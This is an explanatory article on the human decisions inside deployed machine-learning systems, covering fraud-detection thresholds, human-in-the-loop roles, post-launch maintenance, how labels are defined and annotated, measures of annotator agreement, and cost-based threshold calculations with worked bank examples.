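# Human decisions in deployed machine-learning systems: labels, thresholds, monitoring and retraining

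## What a deployed machine-learning system is and where people decide

Machine learning is a way of building software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. It produces a model, a formula (often very large) that takes a description of a case and returns a number or a category. A deployed system is a trained model in real use, together with the software, rules and people around it. Banks use such systems to block stolen cards, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, and online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules.

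A bank's model might score 10,000 card payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. These round figures keep the arithmetic simple, but real fraud is rarer. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used data from the payment company Worldline in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, or 20 in 10,000. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025) put fraud at around 0.002% of the value of all types of payment in the European Economic Area in 2024.

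### From a payment to a score

The bank's software describes each payment as a list of numbers called features. These include the amount, the shop's terminal, and context such as the cardholder's average spending or the place of the previous purchase. Carcillo and colleagues used 32 features. Engineers choose the features, and a model cannot learn patterns that the features don't capture.

Engineers train the model on past payments, each with a label, "fraudulent" or "genuine", that records the answer taken as correct. A training program adjusts the model until its output separates the two groups as well as possible. In part of their work, Carcillo and colleagues used a random forest, a common type of model that builds many decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the features) and combines their answers. The model gives each new payment a score between 0 and 1, which people usually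 read as the probability of fraud. That reading is correct only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about one in ten of the payments scored 0.10 is fraudulent. A model can rank payments sensibly and still give scores that are too high or too low throughout.

### From a score to an action

A score has no effect until somebody decides what the system should do with it. The simplest way is to set a threshold, a score at or above which the system acts. Suppose the bank sets the threshold at 0.5, and on a given day 150 payments reach it, 80 of them fraudulent. The other 70 are false positives, legitimate payments that the bank holds up. The 20 frauds that scored below 0.5 are false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 80 out of 150, or 53%. Recall, the share of all frauds that the system flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Accuracy would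 be a poor guide here because a system that approved everything would be correct on 9,900 of 10,000 payments and catch no fraud. A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Banks rarely use only one threshold. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the more usual arrangement of two. The system approves payments with scores up to the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. The organisation also sets separate limits on the share of fraud among automatically approved payments and the share of honest customers among automatically blocked ones. *ARMS* (2020) describes a design in which a layer of rules turns each model score into an acceptance, an alert or a refusal. A rule can combine the score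 with other facts, such as an unusually large amount. A priority ranking resolves conflicts between rules, and rules can be switched on or off at any time.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes these parts in order. A payment first goes through the terminal's checks on the PIN and the balance, then a set of blocking rules, all within milliseconds. Scoring rules and the trained model follow shortly after authorisation, and investigators come last. The chapter describes the investigators' layer as the only one that requires human intervention. It also says that investigators write the blocking and scoring rules and choose the scores that the scoring rules assign, so these automatic layers depend on human judgement too. One scoring rule, for example, assigns a score of 0.95 to any purchase made less than an hour after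 another on a different continent.

### How outcomes return as training data

Investigators open each suspicious payment in a case-management tool, phone the cardholder and record the payment as genuine or fraudulent. This record goes back into the system as a label. In the case study by Carcillo and colleagues, the system raised 100 alerts a day, a number based on cost and how the work was organised. The model for detecting fraudulent cards had one component trained on investigators' recent labels and another trained on older payments whose true status was by then reasonably certain.

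This way of collecting labels skews them towards the sort of fraud the model already catches, because investigators mostly check payments that scored high. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on using language models in fraud investigations, notes that alert systems in practice also send a random selection of payments for manual review to find unfamiliar kinds of fraud. Random checks take a lot of investigators' time for each fraud they find. In the example bank, 100 of them would turn up one fraud on average. Carcillo and colleagues conclude that it is impractical for a working system to choose all its checks at random, and somebody has to decide how to split the investigators' day between checking likely frauds and looking for unfamiliar ones.

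Other outcomes arrive later, through disputes, police inquiries or chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a payment after the cardholder complains. Deng proves that this delay forces a further human decision. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, yet every payment the system approves today could be genuine at one and fraudulent at the other. No calculation on those records could tell the banks apart. To guarantee that today's automatic approvals stay within the error limit, a bank therefore has to make an assumption about how quickly fraud can change. In Deng's method, the organisation fixes that assumption before it inspects the results of its audits. If it overestimates the pace of change, the error limit still holds, but analysts have more payments to review. If it underestimates the pace, the guarantee weakens, and it weakens more the older the evidence is.

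### What "human in the loop" means

To say that an automated system still involves human judgement, people usually say it has a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define the phrase as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. This definition matches common usage, and it covers very different jobs. At the bank, one person labels payments so that engineers can train the model. Another approves or overrides single outputs, such as by lifting a block while the customer waits at the till. Someone else supervises the whole system and can change it or switch it off. A bank could employ any one of these people without the others. For example, it could pay for careful labelling, let the system block cards with no one checking, and still advertise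 a human in the loop.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to three lineages, and each asks something different of the person:

- In aviation, the person is a user who must prevent unintended harm, like a pilot who watches an autopilot and takes over when it fails. The job calls for attention and practised skill.
- In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. The job calls for authority, and for enough time and information to refuse.
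- In machine learning, the person's interactions with the system serve as material for further training. The job calls for correct and consistent answers, and the person may never learn what became of any particular case.

The weapons debate has the most precise terms for human control. Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command, "on-the-loop" weapons that select targets and fire under an operator who can override them, and "out-of-the-loop" weapons that need no human input. It also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was too limited to matter, so the classification depended on what the operator could actually do as well as on whether there was one. Mitchell and colleagues see the lineages meeting in today's AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and argue that overseeing such programs erodes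 the skills that oversight requires.

*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) lists ten recurring designs for involving people in machine-learning systems: four for training a model, four for operating it, and two that help people and models cooperate. In "active learning", a training design, the software picks the examples that a person should label. In "active moderation", an operating design, the system passes only its uncertain cases to a person. "Thumbs up or down" lets users correct an output as they work. The catalogue covers designs that involve users and subject experts, and excludes those built around data scientists and engineers. It therefore leaves out much of the work of supervising a whole system, such as choosing a threshold or approving a new version.

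### Case review and maintenance decisions

Human decisions about a deployed system can usefully be separated by how many cases they affect. In case review, a person checks a single output, before or after it takes effect. A maintenance decision determines how the system treats all later cases. For example, an investigator who clears a payment helps one customer, while a manager who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the treatment of 10,000 payments a day, about 3.65 million a year, and will probably never look at any of them.

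| Decision at the example bank | Who typically makes it | What it affects | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or block a flagged payment | Investigator or analyst | One payment, one card | Case review |
| Record the payment as genuine or fraudulent | Investigator | One payment, plus a small part of the training data | Case review |
| Write a blocking or scoring rule | Investigator | Every later payment that fits the rule | Maintenance |
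| Set thresholds and limits on errors | Fraud manager | Every later payment | Maintenance |
| Fix the number of alerts and random checks | Fraud manager | Which payments a person ever sees | Maintenance |
| Choose features, retrain, release a new version | Engineers | Every later score | Maintenance |

The boundary separates kinds of decisions rather than job titles, since the same investigator does both kinds of work. It is also slightly blurred. One label barely changes a model, but a thousand labels recorded under a mistaken instruction will change it, and that instruction was a maintenance decision.

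With 100 alerts a day, no one reviews the other 9,900 of the bank's 10,000 payments. Maintenance decisions alone determine what happens to them. Anyone who looks only for case review would therefore conclude that the system is almost entirely automatic.

### What engineers reported about running deployed models

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how much maintenance work people do in practice. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers who had each been responsible for a model in real use. The engineers described running a model as repetitive, largely manual work shared across teams. The researchers had expected this work to be easier to automate and to need less human intervention than building a model, which earlier research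 had shown takes a great deal of manual cleaning, exploration and trial and error.

The researchers recruited in rounds during the academic year 2021–22, approaching three to five candidates each time. They began with their faculty members' professional contacts, which yielded mostly people from the western United States, from large companies, and from fields such as self-driving cars and cloud computing. To correct for this, they advertised in online communities and looked for engineers at smaller firms. The final group had six people each from small companies (under 100 employees), medium ones and large ones (1,000 or more). Twelve of the 18 still worked in the western United States, and all had at least five years' experience. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) report that 22% were women and flag this as a possible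 sign of sampling bias. Each interview was a video call of 45 to 75 minutes with open questions. The team tagged passages of the transcripts by topic, merged the tags into themes, and used the findings to choose whom to approach next. The main themes had settled by the sixteenth interview, and the remaining interviews confirmed them.

From the transcripts the researchers drew four stages of work, which repeat for as long as a model stays in use.

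**Data preparation.** Scheduled programs do much of the work at this stage. They collect and clean new data, and at many companies they also retrain the model, which means fitting it on newer data. People chose the schedule, but none of the engineers reported a scientific procedure for doing so, and one in financial technology called the choice "finger to the wind". Intervals ranged from hourly to every few months and could differ between models in the same company. One company retrained daily because a single daily job was simplest to manage. Another started each training run when the previous one finished, which took three to four hours.

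The labels that retraining depends on often came late. An engineer in finance reported that feedback sometimes never came and otherwise arrived at least two weeks late, so a fault could go unnoticed for that long. To make up for late or missing labels, one company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples by hand every day, and another spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data.

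**Experimentation.** Engineers test changes that might improve the model, more often new features than new kinds of model. They were glad to let software run and record the trials but wanted to choose the next trial themselves. One criticised running experiments just to keep expensive processors busy, because it takes the place of thinking about which experiment is worth running.

**Evaluation and deployment.** Ten of the 18 engineers described staged releases, in which a new version goes to a test environment, then to a small share of users, then to larger shares. Most organisations used one to four stages, and the whole process could take months. Retraining was automatic, but engineers read the results at each stage and approved the next step by hand. The research team had expected that software could release a change once it passed its tests. Engineers also had to agree with colleagues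 on what counted as success. At a company that makes a website builder, a new model went into full use only if a significantly larger percentage of people subscribed. At another firm, three people met weekly to review the model's failed predictions, and analysts then gathered similar cases for future tests.

**Monitoring and response.** Six engineers described on-call rotas in which one person is responsible for a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for each fault and writes a report at the end of the shift. One engineer estimated that 90% of automatic alerts needed no immediate action, and another said that no one knew where to set the thresholds that trigger them.

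When a model failed, engineers often wrote a rule by hand because retraining took too long. One language-processing system kept failing to recognize the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings, so its engineer added a rule that matched similar strings of letters. At a firm with a customer-support chatbot, staff blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time of day, because the model had no information about opening hours. Several teams also kept an older or simpler model ready for a rollback, a return to an earlier version. The handwritten rules accumulated, and one engineer considered them too risky to remove even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them.

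Most technical steps in the systems Shankar and colleagues describe ran automatically. People chose schedules, judged results, approved releases and repaired faults, and nearly all of this work was maintenance in the sense above. The 18 detailed accounts from different companies are good evidence that such work exists across many industries.

The interviews cannot show how common any practice is, how many hours it takes, or whether companies that do more of it have better models. "Ten of 18" describes only these engineers, not the industry. The engineers described their own work, and the researchers did not speak to product managers or other colleagues who might have described it differently. They also did not ask specifically about fairness, risk or data governance. Because the researchers recruited people whose job was to retrain, monitor and release models, they missed companies whose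 systems ran without such a person. The finding that deployed models need continual human work is therefore better supported for the systems in the sample than for machine learning in general.

The study also predates most work with AI agents. Its engineers mainly ran models that made one prediction at a time, in fields such as advertising, banking and retail. The agents that Mitchell and colleagues discuss take long series of intermediate actions, faster than a person can meaningfully review them. The interviews provide no evidence on how people maintain such agents, or on whether an agent could now take an on-call shift, choose the next experiment or write the rule for the Egyptian president's name.

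## Labels: deciding what counts as a correct answer

Engineers use labels, the answers recorded as correct, both to train a model and to test it, so a mistake in defining them can go unnoticed for a long time. If a bank's definition of fraud leaves out some kind of theft, the model learns to classify that kind of theft as legitimate, and a test that uses the same definition counts those classifications as correct.

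### Labels that the world supplies and labels that people create

An observed label records whether an event happened, such as a borrower repaying a loan, which the lender can check in its accounts. No event settles whether a post is hateful or an essay is well argued, so somebody has to read it and decide, and a created label records that judgement.

Observed labels need human decisions too. A lender must decide how late a payment has to be before the loan counts as unpaid, and whether that event is a good measure of what it cares about. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need care has records of spending but not of need, so its data scientists may train a model to predict cost. Those labels can be accurate and still mislead, because a patient who needs treatment but never gets it costs very little. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call such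 stand-ins proxy labels. Their examples of what people want to measure with them include disease status, the toxicity of online comments and future job performance.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose what to predict. Most worked with whatever data they already had and adjusted the label until it was good enough. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart conditions. These were hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function. The model's inputs already included closely related kidney measurements, so it was unclear whether the new model had found anything useful. The data scientist accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

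Another interviewee worked with a vet to define diseases in pets' medical records. They applied a draft definition, read the clinical notes of animals it had misclassified, and added a rule (about white blood cell counts, for example). They repeated this 20 to 30 times and were content to leave about 10% of cases mislabelled. The interviewees were often flexible about whether a label captured the right thing, but several had a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy, unlike the quality of a definition, is a single number.

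### How a labelling operation runs

To create labels in bulk, an organisation uses annotators, who examine each case and record an answer. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of annotation and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. Most annotation operations follow roughly the same sequence.

A manager first writes guidelines that define the categories. The manager also has to choose the unit to label, which can change the results. One interviewee's team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and had to choose between labelling sentences and longer passages. Annotators could agree more easily on longer passages, but a stereotype repeated three times in one exchange then counted only once, although repetition gives it more force.

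*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a pilot next, in which at least two experts label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles without seeing each other's answers. They then measure how often they agreed and discuss the cases where they differed. The discussion shows which definitions are vague, and the team rewords, adds or merges categories before the main round.

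Annotators usually still disagree after the guidelines are revised. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports a study in which five annotators labeled every item, using guidelines refined on about 50 pilot items. All five answers differed on only about 1% of items, which the paper cites as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five categories would all differ just 3.8% of the time, and with four categories they could never all differ.

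Somebody then has to settle the remaining disagreements, a step known as adjudication. The simplest method is a majority vote. Medical projects often use a senior expert instead, as in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of an AI system that answers questions about patients with a blood cancer. Two expert annotators worked on each question independently. If their answers differed, a senior haematologist saw both side by side, with the evidence for each, and could choose either or write a third. If only one annotator had answered, the haematologist checked that answer before accepting it. The test excluded any question that neither annotator could answer.

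Adjudication often exposes another gap in the guidelines, and the manager revises them again. This helps only if unclear guidelines caused the problem. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of bad labels. The table applies them to posts that a platform wants to label as hateful or acceptable.

| Cause | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator skips the end of a long post | Retrain, give feedback or remove the annotator |
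| Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the case | The guidelines never mention slurs inside quotation marks | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility: the case lacks the necessary information | A reply makes no sense without the deleted post above it | Supply more context or drop the case |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or beliefs | Annotators differ over a joke about religion | Clarify the instructions or change the categories |
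| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator answered | A language model fills in a survey of human opinion | Filter out those answers |

### Reliability and Cohen's kappa

Labels are a form of measurement, so they should be both reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

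Annotation teams mostly check reliability by comparing annotators with one another. Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 posts as hateful ("yes") or acceptable ("no").

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Ana: no** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 posts, or 70%. Some of that agreement would happen even if neither of them read anything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

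kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept the same share of yes answers but assigned them at random. Both would say yes to 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of posts and no to 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so they would agree on 50.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means Ana and Ben achieved about 39% of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

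The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose on another 100 posts Ana and Ben both say yes to 2, both say no to 90, and disagree on the other 8, with each saying yes to 4 of them. They now agree on 92%, but kappa falls to about 0.29. Nearly all their agreement comes from obviously harmless posts, and they mostly disagree about which posts are hateful.

Researchers have no settled standard for good agreement between annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many mathematically equivalent, and report that the threshold for a "good" score is unclear. They also found that researchers rarely give the same annotator the same case twice to check for consistency. Of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research, 56 reported doing so.

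### Why perfect agreement can still be wrong

High agreement among reviewers is evidence only that they judge answers consistently. In the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If the guidelines require reviewers to check only the eligibility rules, they will all pass the answer, even though people who rely on it could miss the deadline.

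To catch such a mistake, somebody has to compare the labels with something other than more labels made under the same guidelines. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed asked experts to label a sample. Most looked through some of the labels to see whether they seemed sensible, but they rarely wrote down or published the results. Several said they pursued high agreement because outsiders expected to see it, though they knew it did not prove the labels were correct.

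### When a model suggests the answer

Agreement is even less informative when annotators see the same suggested answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 paid participants recruited through Prolific. They read quotations from group conversations held in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a theme counted as correct if at least three chose it.

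A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. The first saw them as plain text, the second as text with a note that they came from AI, and the third as answers already highlighted on the screen. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 model and with conversations from Boston.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
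|---|---|---|
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Suggested themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4's output was the same in both columns, so its F1 score rose only because the labels had become closer to its suggestions. Llama's score went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of suggested themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the answers were already highlighted. A team that judged its labels by how often annotators agreed would have seen this as a large improvement.

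Annotators in the assisted groups reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on built-in test questions. They also took longer, though this may be because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that suggestions saved no time here, but not that they slow people down.

GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels in one study enough that a health department would draw different conclusions from its findings. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions as plain text found 19.

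Schroeder and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers, so some suggestions may have pointed annotators to themes they would otherwise have missed. The participants were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts might be harder to sway. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and may suggest better labels, but a label that a person took from a model still can't serve as an independent test of that model. A team that wants to use suggestions can set aside some cases for people to label without them.

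### How often researchers describe their methods

Readers can detect such problems only if researchers explain how they obtained their labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human evaluations of long model-written texts in papers from major language-processing conferences. From 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025, they used keywords and then a vote among three language models to find 1,891 that seemed relevant. They sampled 356 from 2024 and 2025, of which 284 qualified. Five people then read the papers and recorded which of 20 basic facts about its human evaluation each paper reported.

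Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 facts, and none reported them all. Most gave the number of texts judged (85%) and the number of annotators (77%), which was usually two or three. Only about half included the guidelines, 46% reported a measure of agreement, and around 30% explained how they had settled disagreements, most often by majority vote.

These figures are probably generous, because the readers gave credit for any mention of a fact, however thin. However, some researchers may have taken steps they didn't report. In a trial on five papers, the readers matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, although the study gives 73% and 0.54 in another passage. The study covers only academic research. Companies that label data for their own systems publish less, so their practice is harder to judge.

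### Why labelling continues after launch

A deployed system keeps meeting cases that its guidelines did not foresee. Suppose that criminals begin to trick a bank's customers into sending money themselves. The customer authorised the payment, so the bank has to decide whether it counts as fraud before investigators can label it consistently. (Payments that the system never flagged may get no label at all.)

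Labels also become outdated when policies change. If a platform bans a word it used to allow, its old labels still reflect the old rule, and a model trained on them will keep approving the word. Somebody has to find the affected cases and relabel or discard them. Tallam recommends rechecking earlier batches whenever a team corrects its guidelines. She also points out that a chatbot can reply in flawless Hindi but cite a procedure that the government replaced three months ago. A reviewer using last year's reference answers would mark that reply correct.

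People's standards can change as they work, even when the cases and the policy stay the same. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine software practitioners using a tool for checking a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool used their marks to choose automatic checks.

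Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered many of them while grading. Some added a rule when they met a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted a rule they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. The study had only nine volunteers, in sessions of about an hour, so it cannot show how common this is or whether criteria would eventually settle. The researchers doubt that they would, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar process on a chatbot project, where experts reworded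 their criteria and changed their scales after comparing the chatbot's answers with automatic scores.

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They can vote for either one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting does not explain the rise. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but in 2024 the stronger model of each pair still won about as often as before.

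The voting records do not include the text of the questions, so the researchers could control for difficulty only indirectly. They also could not tell whether voters had come to expect more or were reading more carefully. The voters were members of the public with no written guidelines, and paid annotators might shift less. Even so, the result suggests that teams should be careful about mixing "acceptable" labels from different years. Chen and colleagues propose including some of the same items in every round of evaluation and measuring how the verdicts on them change. When they used other models' votes to correct each model's record, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

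Two smaller studies asked the same people to judge the same thing again:

- Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent, and a person's score had to move by more than 4.4 points before the researchers could treat it as a real change of opinion. Despite the title, this is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in any direction.
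- In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated 71 of their conversations with a language model again after about two days. Only their trust in the answers changed by a statistically significant amount, mostly downwards. The result narrowly passed the usual test, and since the researchers compared several ratings, it could be a fluke.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

Most labelling operations end with one answer per case, and researchers disagree about whether that is the right goal. The traditional view is that each case has a correct label and that disagreement between annotators is noise. Annotators sometimes misread instructions or press the wrong button, and combining several answers cancels out many of these mistakes. A single answer is also convenient. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their cases were truly ambiguous but needed one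 label for the next step.

The opposing view is that many disagreements are legitimate. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how software detects sexism in Arabic, recounts earlier work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another. People kept disagreeing as the researchers collected more answers, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and argue that preserving differences of opinion is an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*). They focus mainly on the data used to teach language models which answers people prefer. In two such datasets, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and according to the analysis they cite, pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

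A majority vote hides disagreement between annotators. If all five annotators call one post hateful and only three of five call another hateful, both posts get the label "hateful", and nothing in the data shows that the second was contested. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition whose organisers instead score models on how well they predict the spread of answers. If annotators split 60 to 40 and a model predicts 70 to 30, it is off by 10 points on each answer. If the model were scored against a single label, it would lose marks for not being certain.

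Xu and colleagues accept that keeping every view costs more and that error is difficult to tell from real disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that teams should fix disagreement that comes from mistakes or poor instructions, but keep disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. Asking the same people again can help to separate the two. An annotator who gives a different answer each time is probably guessing, while two annotators who disagree but each repeat their own answer probably hold different views. This test is less reliable when annotators' standards shift over time. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use statistics to divide the variation in labels among causes such as difficult cases, an annotator's general leaning and temporary circumstances.

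The case for storing individual answers is stronger than the case for always acting on them. A team that keeps all five answers can calculate the majority later, but it cannot recover the answers once it discards them. The system still has to remove the post or leave it up. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling and also publishes the dissenting opinions. A vote among annotators is not always a good way to decide whose view prevails. In Tallam's example, reviewers are split over whether a customer-service chatbot should offer a refund at once or first try to fix the problem. She argues that the company should decide this instead of hired annotators, because it is a question of business policy.

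### Who does the labelling, and on what terms

Annotators include bank investigators who label payments as part of their job, doctors, students, freelancers and crowdworkers who take small tasks through a website. Of the papers in the study by Mei and colleagues that gave some information about their annotators, 50% used people described as experts in the subject, 31% students and 13% the papers' own authors. Companies, by contrast, often outsource labelling to low-wage workers in lower-income countries, Harvey and colleagues report in a summary of research on labour. Some of these workers suffer psychological harm from reading or viewing toxic material. Tasks that ask workers to produce new data can also put their privacy at risk.

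Managers often suspect annotators of giving careless answers for quick money. They monitor the work, reject labels below their standards and withhold payment for them. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated low agreement between annotators as proof of error and refused to pay large numbers of them. When many annotators disagree, the cause is more likely an ambiguous or impossible task, so these annotators may have lost money because of someone else's poor instructions. Withholding pay over disagreement can also make the labels worse, because it gives annotators a reason to guess what the others will say.

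There is little evidence on annotators' pay and conditions. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America, nine of whom had managed annotation projects, so their accounts reveal little about outsourced work. Mei and colleagues found that 29% of papers mentioned payment and 35% named the platform or channel used to recruit annotators. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

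## Thresholds: deciding how high a score must be before the system acts

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false positive does compared with a false negative. If the scores are calibrated, that comparison determines the threshold exactly.

### The rule for a calibrated score

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

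p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, it is 0.1.

Clinicians often express the same rule as the number of unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and advanced surgery is commonly recommended at 10% or above. Of ten patients who each score exactly 10%, one on average has cancer, so a surgeon who gives all ten the advanced operation accepts nine false positives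 for one true positive. Patients with higher scores are more likely to have cancer, so the ratio across everybody above the threshold is lower than nine to one.

Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold by maximising a statistic. A popular one, the Youden index, is recall plus the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly, minus one. Maximising it assumes that recall and this share matter equally, and implies that the best threshold equals the share of positive cases in the data. In the ADNEX study, 49% of cases were positive, so a surgeon who followed the index would treat a missed cancer as about as harmful as one unnecessary operation.

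The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose a bank's costs imply a threshold of 0.15, but its model gives a score of 0.20 to payments that are fraudulent 10% of the time. The bank will flag those payments when it should approve them. The formula also assumes that staff can deal with every case the system flags and that every miss costs the same, although missing a fraudulent payment of 2,000 costs more than missing one of 20.

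### Working out the cost at the example bank

Suppose the example bank's model sorts its 10,000 daily payments into three bands.

| Score band | Payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Low | 9,600 | 10 | 0.1% |

If a missed fraud costs the bank 200 and a false alarm costs 10, the threshold is 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The middle band is above this threshold and the low band is far below it, so the bank should flag the top two bands. If a false alarm costs 30, the threshold rises to 30 ÷ 230, or 13%, and the bank should flag only the top band. Adding up the cost of the errors confirms this.

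| Policy | False alarms | Missed frauds | Daily cost if a false alarm costs 10 | Daily cost if a false alarm costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Flag the high band | 40 | 40 | 8,400 | **9,200** |
| Flag the high and middle bands | 310 | 10 | **5,100** | 11,300 |
| Flag everything | 9,900 | 0 | 99,000 | 297,000 |

The two columns use the same payments and scores, and differ only in the cost the bank assigns to stopping an honest customer. Which of the two middle policies is better depends on whether that cost is above or below about 22.

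The bank may not have enough staff to use the threshold this calculation gives. Flagging the top two bands produces 400 cases a day. If investigators can check only 250, they can cover the high band and half of the middle one, and the threshold becomes the 250th-highest score. If a false alarm costs 10 and the half they check is typical of the middle band, the bank now misses 25 frauds and raises 175 false alarms, at a cost of 6,750 a day. That is 1,650 a day more than if they could check all 400, or 11 for each of the 150 payments left unchecked. A manager can compare that figure with the cost of hiring another investigator.

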